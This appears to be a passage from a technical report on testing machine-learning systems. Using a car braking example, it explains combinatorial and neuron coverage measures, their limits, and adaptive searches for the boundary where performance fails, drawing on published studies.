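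If the impossible pairs stayed in the count, coverage could never reach 100 per cent, and a reader could not tell whether the missing part was a real gap. The team also cannot run a planned test that contains an impossible pair, so it loses the other pairs in that test. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) gives the example of a car that cannot be in gear unless the key is in the ignition. Existing software can plan tests around such rules once someone has written them as logical formulas.

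The team should remove only impossible combinations of conditions, not rare ones. Full sun during heavy rain is unusual but does happen, and glare from a wet road could impair a camera's view, so deleting that pair would hide a gap in coverage.

### Counting combinations of a few factors

The strictest coverage measure is the share of complete combinations that appear in the tests, which stays close to zero for any test programme the team could afford. The most lenient counts single levels, and five tests are enough to include all 50 of them. Between these extremes lies t-way coverage, the share of all valid combinations of levels of any t factors that appear in at least one test:

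t-way coverage = (different valid t-way combinations in the tests) / (all valid t-way combinations).

With k factors of v levels each and no impossible combinations, the denominator is

C(k, t) × v^t,

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors out of k. For simplicity, the calculations below ignore the five impossible pairs. Ten factors form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of levels, which makes 1,125. A single test sets all ten factors, so it contains 45 pairs of levels. The team therefore needs at least 1,125 / 45 = 25 tests to cover them all.

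| Factors combined (t) | Combinations to cover | Combinations in one test | Lower limit on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 1,125 | 45 | 25 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 120 | 125 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 210 | 625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1 | 9,765,625 |

A higher t can expose failures that need more factors to coincide, but each step up multiplies the lower limit by five.

The braking team cannot cover every pair of levels with just 25 tests. Those tests would have to contain every pair exactly once, so each level would appear in exactly five of them. For each of the ten factors, any given test would share its level with four others. No other test could share two levels with it, because that pair would then appear twice. The ten factors would therefore require 40 other tests, but only 24 remain.

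It can manage with 45. Number the levels of each factor from 0 to 4, and split the factors into two groups of five, numbered 0 to 4 within each group. For each of the 25 choices of a and b from 0 to 4, run a test in which factor j of both groups has the level

(a + j × b) mod 5,

meaning the remainder after division by 5. Any two factors with different numbers then go through all 25 pairs of levels. Two factors with the same number always have equal levels, so their 20 unequal pairs are still missing. Twenty more tests supply them, each with one group entirely at one level and the other group entirely at another.

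At 100 runs per test and a minute per run, the 45 tests take just over three days, while testing all 9,765,625 complete combinations would take about 1,860 years. The 45 tests cover every pair of values, but at most 36 per cent of the triples and only one in 217,000 of the complete combinations.

Careful planning matters less as the number of tests grows. On average, 45 combinations picked at random would cover about 84 per cent of the pairs, and 200 would cover more than 99.9 per cent. Pair coverage well below 100 per cent in a test set of thousands of examples is therefore a sign that the examples are unevenly spread.

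### Why small combinations may be enough

The argument for counting pairs or triples is based on how ordinary software fails. In the early 2000s, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined failure reports for software that included medical devices, a web browser and a web server. They found that one or two conditions were usually enough to trigger a failure, and that no failure required more than six at once. If no failure in a program depends on more than t factors, and the levels capture everything relevant about each factor, then tests with full t-way coverage will trigger every failure.

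This pattern makes sense for hand-written programs. A programmer's mistake is often in a branch that runs only under certain conditions, such as a speed above 40 km/h on a wet road, and a branch seldom depends on many conditions. A neural network has no such branches. It adds up weighted contributions from the whole image, so several small effects can combine to cause a failure.

Suppose the pedestrian detector gives a clearly visible person a score of 0.85 and reports a pedestrian whenever the score is above 0.5. An unlit road, heavy rain, dark clothing and a wet lens each reduce the score by 0.1. The detector still reports the person under any three of these conditions, when the score is 0.55, but not under all four, when it falls to 0.45. The plan of 45 tests contains at most 7 per cent of the four-way combinations, so it would probably miss this failure.

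Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, applied the method to neural networks and borrowed the argument about small combinations from ordinary software. Chandrasekaran, Lanus and colleagues (2024), a group from Virginia Tech and NIST that includes Kuhn, describe uses for combinatorial coverage throughout the life of a machine learning system and say it has the potential to overcome key limitations in testing. The measure carries over to learned systems because it works for any list of examples, including training data. If the braking detector's training pictures contain no wheelchair users in fog, a count of pairs will reveal it. But determining whether failures of learned systems also depend on only a few factors requires evidence from those systems.

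### Predicting larger combinations from smaller ones

Some of that evidence comes from *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), which describes a testing program of the same name. The program alters pictures or sentences in several ways, such as blurring a picture or adding typing errors to a sentence. Each alteration has a severity from 0 (none) to 5. Each test applies one combination of severities to a whole collection of examples and measures the share that the network still classifies correctly.

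Three kinds of alteration, each with six settings including none, give 6^3 = 216 tests. One has no alteration, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. TestifAI runs the 91 tests with up to two alterations and predicts the other 125. Because alterations often interact, it makes these predictions with a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees, fitted to the completed tests. A statistical model like this, which predicts the results of unrun tests with little computation, is called a surrogate model. If the alterations acted independently, multiplying their separate effects would be enough. A network that keeps 90, 80 and 70 per cent of its answers right under three separate alterations would then keep 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent, under all three.

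Arif and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, small colour pictures, street scenes, traffic signs and pairs of questions that might mean the same thing. They ran all 216 tests for each task to check the predictions. More than 90 per cent of the predicted shares were within 0.1 of the true ones, although this figure includes the 91 tests used to train the forest. A harder check used the 27 tests in which all three severities were 3 or more, none of which were used in training. The average error on those tests was at most 0.109 in any task. The method needed roughly 60 to 80 per cent fewer runs of the network than full testing, partly because it stops a test early once the result settles.

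Arif and colleagues then compared their choice of tests with the same number of tests chosen at random. Tests with few alterations consistently led to better predictions, both for three kinds of alteration and for four, where there are 1,296 tests. In these tasks, single alterations and pairs revealed much of what happened in larger combinations. The pattern was weaker for digits and traffic signs, where severe combinations had less predictable effects. The predictions can be wrong when three alterations interact in a way that no pair reveals. If testers suspect such an interaction, Arif and colleagues recommend using some of the available tests for three-way combinations.

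An error of 0.1 is small for a general picture of a network's weaknesses, but it is ten times the failure rate that the braking system's makers permit. Such predictions could help the team decide where to test next, but would not be enough to place a combination in the known-acceptable region.

For the braking table, TestifAI's scheme would start from one favourable setting of all ten factors and change one or two at a time. This would take 761 tests, compared with 45 in the pairwise plan, and Arif and colleagues have not tried the scheme with ten factors. But failures would be easier to explain. If a test with two changed factors fails, the cause must lie in those two changes, whereas a failure in the pairwise plan could come from any of the 45 pairs of settings in that test, or from a larger combination.

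Combined alterations can also produce pictures that nobody could recognise, and failing on those is hardly a fault in a network. Arif and colleagues used a statistical score to estimate how far altered pictures differed from ordinary ones. In one street scene, four alterations with a total severity of 10 left a plausible picture, while three alterations with the same total probably did not. These two pictures had different scores, but some recognisable small colour pictures had the same scores as unrecognisable ones, so someone who knows the application still has to decide which pictures count.

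### Features learned from the data

In all these methods, people choose the factors. Dola and colleagues instead derive them from the training data with a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and another reconstructs the picture from the list. For dSprites, a collection of pictures of simple white shapes on a black background, five of the numbers roughly correspond to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. Each number serves as a factor, and intervals of its range serve as levels. A filter first discards test pictures that differ too much from the training data, and the program then counts t-way combinations as before.

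In a small demonstration, Dola and colleagues put four pictures through this process. The filter rejected one that was entirely black. Five numbers with four intervals each gave 20 possible levels, and the other three pictures contained 11 of them, so 1-way coverage was 55 per cent. The second network can turn a list of numbers back into a picture, so the researchers could generate pictures to fill the gaps. Two were enough to reach 100 per cent.

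Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, use a related measure that counts complete combinations of intervals. If each of d numbers is divided into k intervals, coverage is the share of the k^d possible combinations that appear in the tests. This is practical for two numbers with ten intervals each, which give 100 combinations, but Dola and colleagues put the total at around 10^81 for several of their data sets. In experiments with nine networks, Byun and colleagues found that their measure led to better-balanced test sets than neuron-based measures, with little loss in the number of failures found. The results depended heavily on the data, the network and the settings.

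A good measure of variety should rise more with new kinds of pictures than with more pictures of the same kind. Dola and colleagues tested this on the dSprites image dataset by adding either some pictures with a new feature, such as a new size, or about nine times as many pictures without one. The pictures with a new feature raised 3-way coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. The difference did not hold up for rotation, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

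They also reported that the networks misclassified more pictures in test sets with higher coverage, with rank correlations between 0.99 and 1. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each test set was made by adding new pictures to the previous one, so neither coverage nor the number of misclassified pictures could fall. Almost any measure that grows with the size of a test set would have produced a similar correlation.

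The percentages also depend on the settings. Dola and colleagues chose to count triples of intervals, with 20 intervals per number, because none of three standard test sets of 10,000 pictures then exceeded 80 per cent. If they had counted single intervals, with only two per number, even a tiny sample would have reached 100 per cent. Different autoencoders also gave different figures for the same pictures.

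The filter can also hide gaps in the training set. If the braking detector's training pictures include no snow, the filter may discard snowy test pictures as too unusual, and the autoencoder will have no number that represents snow. Coverage could then reach 100 per cent without any sign that snow is missing. When people write a table of conditions instead, they can at least include snow.

### Coverage inside the network

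Another family of measures counts what happens inside the network. The idea comes from code coverage, which is useful because a mistake in a line of code cannot show up until a test executes that line. Code coverage reveals little about a neural network, so researchers looked for something that varies more from one input to the next. In 2017, Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, along with a testing program called DeepXplore. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input, and

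neuron coverage = covered neurons / all neurons.

DeepXplore searched for inputs that raised neuron coverage and made several networks trained for the same task disagree. The disagreement served as the test oracle, so nobody had to label the new inputs.

More detailed versions soon followed. One divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Others count neurons whose outputs go beyond that range. Ma and colleagues applied t-way coverage to neurons, treating each as a factor with two levels, on and off. In their example, four inputs produce these states in four neurons:

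| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | off | off | off |
| B | off | on | off | on |
| C | on | off | on | off |
| D | on | on | on | on |

Six pairs of neurons with four combinations each make 24 in total, and the inputs cover 20 of them, or 83 per cent. In the missing four, either neurons 1 and 3 or neurons 2 and 4 are in different states.

Ma and colleagues used this measure to search for adversarial inputs. They started from 50 pictures, having excluded any for which random changes had already found an adversarial input. Almost 10 per cent of the pictures they generated from these 50 were adversarial, while random changes to the same 50 produced none. The method can therefore find failures that random testing misses, but the comparison does not show which method finds more on ordinary starting pictures.

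Critics question what the percentages mean. A tester can read an unexecuted line of code and write a test for it, but Byun and colleagues point out that it is unclear what to do about an uncovered neuron. They also note that coverage depends on the network's design. Some neurons use a sigmoid function, whose output is always above zero, so with a threshold of zero a single input can bring coverage close to 100 per cent. An equally good network whose neurons can also output negative values would score much lower on the same test.

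Unrealistic inputs can also raise neuron coverage. Dola and colleagues cite earlier research in which inputs unlike the training data inflated it, because such inputs often put neurons into unusual states. A team could therefore raise its score by feeding the network pictures that no camera would produce. Arif and colleagues cite findings that higher neuron coverage does not necessarily help testers find more errors and often leads to less natural inputs.

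### Errors and harmless noise in language models

Most of this research used image networks. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (October 2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested neuron coverage and six related measures on language models built on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The models are small by current standards, and the largest, Llama-2, has 7 billion parameters.

For each classification task, Ren and colleagues took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two sets of slightly altered copies. The changes in the noisy set left the model's answer correct, while similar changes in the erroneous set made it wrong. In one task, the model judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" left its answer unchanged, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it. If a coverage measure detects errors, the erroneous copies should raise it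 much more than the noisy ones.

Erroneous copies added only 0.32 percentage points more coverage than noisy ones on average, according to the study's summary. Its results section also gives 0.28, and the values in its table average about 0.23, but the difference is tiny whichever figure is right. For models of Llama-2's type, the measure that counts neurons outside their training range rose by 21.6 points with noisy copies and 22.1 points with erroneous ones. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them, but they are too small to help a tester tell errors from noise.

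Tests could also reach full neuron coverage without exposing any mistakes. With a threshold of 0.25, the BERT model reached 100 per cent coverage on the correctly classified texts alone. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduced coverage on the same texts to 83 per cent.

The measures did better at detecting variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets made up mostly of altered copies of a few texts. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 configurations, each a combination of a model, a measure and its settings. For text-generation tasks, it did so in 18 of 22. In another experiment, they expected coverage to rise when a test set doubled in size, and to rise further when the added texts came from a second category. It did in 30 of 33 configurations. One newer measure, NLC, was less reliable because it depends on how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Adding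 similar texts can reduce that variation, so the NLC score can fall as the team runs more tests, whereas the share of items exercised cannot.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for adversarial texts. Starting from 1,000 texts, they made 10,000 altered versions at random, of which 1,589 were adversarial. In the guided searches, the program kept any altered text that raised coverage and altered it again. The search guided by neuron coverage alone produced 1,604 adversarial texts, and the search guided by three measures together produced 2,045. Using all three measures gained 4.56 percentage points over random alteration, as the abstract reports. The introduction gives the gain as 3.35, which does not match these results.

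The combined search found 29 per cent more adversarial texts than random changes did, which could be worthwhile, but it took about 265 seconds longer. Ren and colleagues compared equal numbers of texts, not equal computing time, so a random search given those extra seconds might have found as many. On this evidence, coverage inside a network may help testers search for failures and check that their examples are varied, but testers can infer little from high coverage about how many failures remain.

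### Reporting the gaps

A coverage figure counts the tests the team ran, whatever the results. The vehicle could hit the dummy in all 45 tests of the pairwise plan, and the tests would still give full pairwise coverage, so the team has to report results separately. It also has to report how many times it ran each test.

The most useful part of a coverage report is the list of missing combinations. The braking team's 1,000 varied tests covered 98 per cent of the levels but didn't include snow, which accounts for 4 per cent of the pairs, 6 per cent of the triples and 20 per cent of the complete combinations. The team could truthfully report pairwise coverage of 96 per cent, but another team might reach the same figure with 45 missing pairs scattered across the table. That second team has tested every level in many settings, while the braking team knows nothing about how the system behaves in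 snow.

Five tests in snow would bring the first team to 100 per cent coverage, but the team would still know very little about braking in snow. Each test would contain nine of the 45 missing pairs, so five tests would cover them all if each of the other factors took a different level in each test.

The team could also reach 100 per cent coverage without testing in winter. If it deleted weather from the list of factors, the missing pairs would disappear from the count. If it merged snow and heavy rain into a single level called "precipitation", the tests in rain would cover that level. Tests in simulated snow would also fill the gap, even if that snow looked nothing like real snow in the camera images. In each case coverage would rise, but the team would know no more about real snow. A reader can spot these problems only if the team reports the factors, the levels, the combinations it excluded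 and why, and which tests were simulated.

Coverage of the detector's inputs, like a proof about the network alone, leaves out the rest of the car. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) warns that tests based mainly on a model's accuracy, the variety of its inputs or neural coverage provide limited evidence about the safety of the whole system. The braking team should therefore state in its report which tests it ran with the brakes connected.

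## Searching for the point where performance fails

A coverage plan fixes the tests before the team has seen any results. Once results come in, the team can use them to choose the next test, and it learns most from a test whose result it cannot predict. If the car stopped with ten metres to spare at 20 km/h, another test at 19 km/h will almost certainly end the same way. Information theory puts a number on this. If a test passes with probability p, its result provides on average

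−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. Results are hardest to predict near the performance boundary, so a team that wants to know where the system stops working should run most of its tests there. The difficulty is that it has to find the boundary first.

### Bisection along one condition

Suppose the braking team wants to know up to what speed the car stops in time on an unlit road, with the other eight conditions fixed. It has a simulator that accepts any speed up to 80 km/h, and it knows that the car passes at a crawl and fails at 80. The simplest method is bisection. The team tests the midpoint of the range, keeps the half that must contain the boundary, and repeats. If the true boundary is at 33.4 km/h, the search goes like this:

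| Test | Speed (km/h) | Result | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | fail | 0 and 40 |
| 2 | 20 | pass | 20 and 40 |
| 3 | 30 | pass | 30 and 40 |
| 4 | 35 | fail | 30 and 35 |
| 5 | 32.5 | pass | 32.5 and 35 |
| 6 | 33.75 | fail | 32.5 and 33.75 |
| 7 | 33.125 | pass | 33.125 and 33.75 |
| 8 | 33.4375 | fail | 33.125 and 33.4375 |

After n tests, bisection leaves a range 80/2^n km/h wide, so eight tests locate the boundary to within 0.5 km/h. A grid with a test every 0.5 km/h needs about 160. Ten times the precision takes eleven tests with bisection and about 1,600 with a grid.

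Bisection needs so few tests because it relies on the assumption that the car passes at every speed below the boundary and fails at every speed above it. If the car also failed between 12 and 14 km/h, the grid would reveal this, but the eight tests above would not.

The table also shows every verdict as certain, but the team has to judge each speed from a limited number of runs. The makers require 99 successes in 100 runs. Suppose the team makes 100 runs at each speed and accepts the car if it collides at most once. If the true collision rate at some speed is 10 per cent, the team would wrongly accept the car only about three times in 10,000, but if the rate is 2 per cent, just over the limit, it would do so 40 per cent of the time. One wrong verdict early in the search puts all the later tests in the wrong half of the range.

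*Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* studies how to find a threshold from noisy observations. Researchers had already proved that choosing tests in response to results helps if the noise rate is bounded, but had not settled whether it helps if the noise is unbounded, which may be the most common case in practice. The braking team faces unbounded noise, because its verdicts get closer to a coin toss as the speed approaches the boundary.

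### From a point to a surface

With two conditions, the boundary is a curve. The car might pass up to 33 km/h when the whole pedestrian is visible and only up to 24 km/h when 40 per cent of the body is hidden, with other limits in between. With three conditions the boundary is a surface, and with all ten it is a nine-dimensional surface that nobody can draw. It may also consist of several separate pieces.

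Bisection does not extend easily to this problem, as Bryan, Schneider and colleagues explain in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*. Bisecting along a straight line between a passed test and a failed one still works, but it finds only one of infinitely many boundary points. Bisecting speed separately for each combination of the other nine conditions would take 5^9 = 1,953,125 searches of eight tests each, or 15.6 million tests, which is more than the number of combinations in the whole table.

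### Adaptive search with a surrogate model

Adaptive search uses a surrogate model to predict results in one part of the space from results in another. TestifAI used a random forest, while boundary searches often use a Gaussian process. For each combination of conditions, a Gaussian process predicts a normal distribution of possible results with mean μ and standard deviation σ, where σ measures how uncertain the prediction is.

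Suppose that before any tests, the team expects a stopping margin of 4 metres with a standard deviation of 3 metres. It then runs one test and measures a margin of 1 metre. If the margin under some other conditions has correlation ρ with the one measured, the model now predicts

μ = 4 + ρ(1 − 4) and σ = 3√(1 − ρ²).

For very similar conditions, with ρ = 0.99, this gives a margin of about 1.0 metre and a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. For quite different conditions, with ρ = 0.2, it gives 3.4 metres and a standard deviation of 2.9, so the test has hardly reduced the uncertainty there. The search then works as follows:

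1. The team runs a few tests spread over the operating domain.
2. It fits the surrogate model to the results.
3. It scores many untested combinations of conditions by how much a test there would help to locate the boundary, and runs the test with the highest score.
4. It adds the result to the data, refits the model and returns to step 3, until it runs out of money or the predicted boundary stops moving.

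Bryan and colleagues proposed a scoring method for step 3 called the straddle rule:

choose the x that maximises 1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − h|.

Here x is a complete set of conditions, μ(x) is the predicted result and σ(x) is the standard deviation of that prediction. The threshold h separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones, and it is 0 metres for the stopping margin. The term |μ(x) − h| is the distance between the prediction and the threshold. The number 1.96 appears because a normally distributed quantity lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95 per cent of the time. The score is therefore positive when the threshold lies inside the model's 95 per cent range, which means that the model cannot yet tell whether the car would pass. Three candidates show how the rule works:

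| Candidate | μ (m) | σ (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost identical to a test the car barely passed | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Close to the predicted boundary, few tests nearby | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.46 |
| Few tests nearby, but a large margin expected | 6.0 | 2.0 | −2.08 |

The team runs the test in the middle row. A test almost identical to an earlier one would add little, and the car will probably pass easily under the conditions in the last row.

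Bryan and colleagues compared scoring rules on artificial functions with known boundaries. For a function of two variables, they counted how many tests each rule needed for the model to put 99 per cent of points on the correct side of the threshold. Random testing needed 617. Always testing where σ was largest needed 207, because it spread tests evenly over the whole space. The straddle rule needed 106. Testing where it was most uncertain which side of the threshold a point was on did not reach 99 per cent in 10,000 tests, because once the search found a point on the boundary, it kept testing around it.

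With four variables and a target of only 95 per cent, the straddle rule needed 1,265 tests and random testing needed 6,254. A rule that multiplied uncertainty about the verdict by the variance did about as well, needing 1,210. The benefit therefore seems to come more from combining closeness to the threshold with uncertainty than from the exact formula. The straddle rule also runs too many tests at the edges of the space, where σ is high because there are few neighbouring tests. The number of tests still rose twelvefold between two variables and four, which is discouraging for a team with ten variables.

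The factor 1.96 is a convention, and *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) replaces it with the square root of a new random draw for each test, taken from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. About one in seven of these square roots exceeds 1.96, so most tests fall closer to the predicted boundary than under the original rule, and a few fall further away.

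### When the result jumps

A Gaussian process usually assumes that results change smoothly, but a braking system can go abruptly from working well to not working at all. Suppose that at 30 km/h the detector sees the pedestrian and the car stops with 3 metres to spare, but at 40 km/h the detector misses the pedestrian, the car doesn't brake, and the simulator records a margin of −20 metres. A straight line between the two results crosses zero at 31.3 km/h, although the jump could be at 38 km/h.

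Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, discuss this problem for engineering simulations. Where a result jumps past the threshold, there may be no conditions that produce the threshold value, so a method that searches for that value may have nothing to find. They instead train a classifier, a support vector machine, on the pass-or-fail verdicts. Their search generates many points along the classifier's current boundary and picks a well-spaced batch of them to test next. On mathematical examples and simulations, this generally needed fewer tests than existing methods, especially when the boundary was strongly curved or had many dimensions.

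The older approach can still help when performance jumps suddenly. When Bryan and colleagues tested a discontinuous function of two variables, the straddle rule needed 963 tests and random testing needed 7,727. The classifier also has a drawback for the braking team, since it treats a car that stopped with 5 centimetres to spare the same as one that stopped with 5 metres to spare. Betti and colleagues assume that the same input always gives the same result, leaving noisy simulations to future work.

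### Underwater vehicles and blurred boundaries

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, a boundary search for unmanned underwater vehicles. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) illustrates it with a vehicle that must reach a waypoint, avoid obstacles and keep enough fuel to get to a recovery point. When one coordinate of an obstacle is 0.80, the vehicle collides. At 0.79, the vehicle has more room and avoids the collision, but then gives up on the waypoint because the way round would take too much fuel.

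This problem has no single threshold, because the vehicle can succeed or fail at its mission and, separately, at staying safe. The tool therefore looks for places where the results of neighbouring tests differ and where the nearest completed test is far away, instead of using the straddle rule. After the search, it groups the results by type of outcome and lists pairs of neighbouring scenarios from different groups, so that an engineer can see which small change altered the outcome. According to Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, naval test facilities used the tool, and engineers used it to design trials that they then ran with a real vehicle at the Keyport naval test site.

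The early versions assumed that a scenario always ends the same way, which is untrue at sea, where currents push the vehicle about and its position estimate drifts. To measure the effect, Mullins and colleagues simulated 40,000 scenarios ten times each, varying the start time and the latitude and longitude of both an obstacle and a no-go area. The vehicle could detect the obstacle by sonar but had to rely on its position estimate to stay out of the no-go area. In one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely in one run, stayed safe but failed its mission in another, and completed its mission but broke a safety rule in a third.

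They then built simple artificial systems with the same kind of noise, in which they knew the true boundary and could control how blurred it was. On the boundary, a test gave the wrong outcome half the time, and errors became rarer further away. They compared their adaptive search with a Sobol design, a standard way of spreading tests evenly over a space. When the boundary was sharp, the adaptive search put more of its tests close to it than the Sobol design did, but this advantage shrank as the blur increased. At a blur with a standard deviation of 0.35, outcomes were uncertain almost everywhere, so the adaptive search spread its tests in the same way as the Sobol design.

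Mullins and colleagues recovered some of the lost information by recording measurements instead of pass/fail results. They grouped the runs by the vehicle's distance from the waypoint and from the recovery point, and the boundaries between these groups stayed in place even when drift made the vehicle consistently miss its target. The two runs in one pass/fail pair differed only in whether the vehicle strayed into a no-go area, while in a pair based on measurements, the vehicle made different decisions about when to return. This is a good reason for the braking team to record the stopping margin in metres as well as whether the car hit the dummy.

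### Pairs of similar inputs

A picture can't be described by a few coordinates, as an obstacle can, so a search needs another way to make small, realistic changes. In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) describe DeepJanus, a tool that makes these changes to a simplified drawing of each input. It moves the points that define the curves of the pen strokes in a handwritten digit, or the bends of the road for a simulated car steered by a neural network.

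DeepJanus starts with an input that the system handles correctly, copies it and alters one of the two. It gives each a score that is positive for correct behaviour and negative for a failure. For the car, this score is half the width of the lane minus the car's distance from the lane's centre, at the worst moment of the drive. If the product of the two scores is negative, one input passes and the other fails, so the boundary must lie between them. Bisection uses the same check. The search also favours pairs whose two inputs are very similar, and pairs that differ from those already found, so that it spreads along the boundary.

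Riccio and Tonella applied this to a well-trained and a poorly trained version of each system. They trained the poorer digit classifier with an unsuitable learning rate and the poorer steering network on a single winding road. They then examined the failing input in each pair. A failure matters only if the system should have handled the input, so they asked people to identify the digits and checked the roads against American design guidelines, which recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 miles per hour.

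| | Well trained | Poorly trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test digits | 99.11% | 84.34% |
| Failing digits that people identified correctly | 69 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Failing roads that met the guidelines | 1 of 142 | 56 of 229 |

The well-trained car failed almost only on bends tighter than the guidelines allow. The one exception was a bend that met the guidelines by less than half a foot. The digit results are less reassuring, because people could still read three-quarters of the pictures that the well-trained classifier got wrong. They were less confident about these than about the other classifier's failures, but only one person judged each picture. A classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time on ordinary test pictures can therefore still fail on many slightly different pictures that people would expect it to handle.

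Riccio and Tonella also measured how far the boundary lay from a simple reference input, such as a straight road. It was further away for the well-trained digit classifier than for the poorly trained one. For the car, the difference was statistically significant on the passing side of the boundary (p = 0.018) but not on the failing side (p = 0.093), although the paper describes it as significant overall. In 100 pairs of failing roads, one from each version of the car, both human judges considered the poorly trained car's road easier to drive in 79 and the well-trained car's in nine.

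### Boundaries based on failure rates

A pair with one pass and one failure does not always mark the edge of a region where the system performs badly. If 2 per cent of tests fail at random throughout a fairly safe region, a search for pairs will still find many there. Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) make this objection to DeepJanus in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*. They instead count a region as unsafe if the share of unsafe inputs in it exceeds a chosen limit, and they search for the boundary by looking for points whose surroundings have a failure rate close to that limit.

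A point's score takes into account the uncertainty in the estimated failure rate around it. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and the estimate around one point is 10 per cent, give or take 5. The true rate could be as high as 15 per cent, which is 10 percentage points from the limit. If the estimate around another point is 50 per cent, give or take 10, the true rate could be as high as 60 per cent, which is 55 points from the limit. The first point gets the better score because its largest possible distance from the limit is smaller. A point with few tests around it has a very uncertain estimate, so it scores poorly until the search has tested more of its neighbours.

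Sharifi and colleagues also run a search that replaces the real detector's outputs with generated ones, such as the detection of a pedestrian who isn't there. Each test combines a driving scenario with a sequence of these outputs and shows whether the rest of the car could handle them. The boundary between the tests the car passes and those it fails does not depend on any particular detector, so it remains valid after the detector is retrained. Engineers could use this boundary in a monitor that checks the detector while the car is driving.

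The search space had 29 dimensions, seven for the scenario and 22 for the invented outputs. Sharifi and colleagues therefore split the problem in two. One population of scenarios and one of output sequences evolve separately, but the program scores each member by combining it with members of the other population. They tried this on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. The car had to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front. Each search had a budget of 1,300 simulations of about five minutes each, and they ran every method ten times. The table gives the average number of distinct points found, depending on how close to the boundary a point had to be, on a scale from 0 to 1:

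| Maximum distance score | Random search | Ordinary genetic algorithm | Cooperative search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| 0.20 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

The cooperative search was much better at finding many different places near the boundary, but not at locating any of them precisely. When the maximum score was set at 0.03, only the ordinary genetic algorithm found any points. No method could find points with a score below 0.01, because 1,300 simulations were too few to estimate any local failure rate that closely. With a similar number of simulations, a team can therefore expect to map a large boundary roughly or a small part of it more precisely, but not both.

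### Autopilots that pass hard tests and fail easy ones

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that finding the boundary often doesn't justify concluding that everything on the safe side is acceptable. They criticise the whole practice of testing vehicles in critical situations, and their objection applies to boundary searches whenever someone uses the results to vouch for untested conditions. The practice assumes that an autopilot is rational, in their terminology, meaning that if it passes a hard test, it also passes easier ones. It also assumes that the autopilot is determinate, meaning that a manoeuvre continues in the same way when a new test starts from any point along it.

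Li and colleagues call test A harder than test B if every safe way of driving through A would also be safe in B. For example, a car might join a main road before an approaching vehicle arrives, with a stationary vehicle further ahead. Moving either of the other vehicles closer makes the test harder, because it removes safe options without adding any. The car's own abilities determine the hardest test it can still pass by driving on. In that test, the approaching vehicle is just far enough away for the car to get in first, and the stationary one is just far enough ahead for the car to stop behind it.

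The tests around this limit covered eight open autopilots. Four are modular, with separate components for tasks such as perception and planning, and four are end-to-end AI systems. The situations were merging, changing lanes, crossing a junction with yield signs and crossing one with traffic lights. Each percentage in the table is a share of the tests in one situation.

| Autopilot | Design | Collisions or other safety failures in easier tests after passing a harder one | Determinate when braking | Determinate when accelerating |
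|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | modular | 3.9% (lane change) | no | no |
| Autoware | modular | none found | no | no |
| Carla | modular | none found | no | no |
| LGSVL | modular | none found | yes | no |
| InterFuser | end-to-end | 1.7% (merging), 3.8% (lane change) | no | no |
| MILE | end-to-end | 7.3% (traffic lights) | no | no |
| Transfuser | end-to-end | 4.2% (merging) | no | no |
| LMDrive | end-to-end | 4.9% (merging) | no | no |

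Five of the eight were therefore not rational. A result of "none found" does not always mean that an autopilot performs well, because one that never passes a hard test cannot go on to fail an easier one. Autoware, for example, failed to change lanes from any of the four starting positions tested, and LGSVL failed at traffic lights from every starting position.

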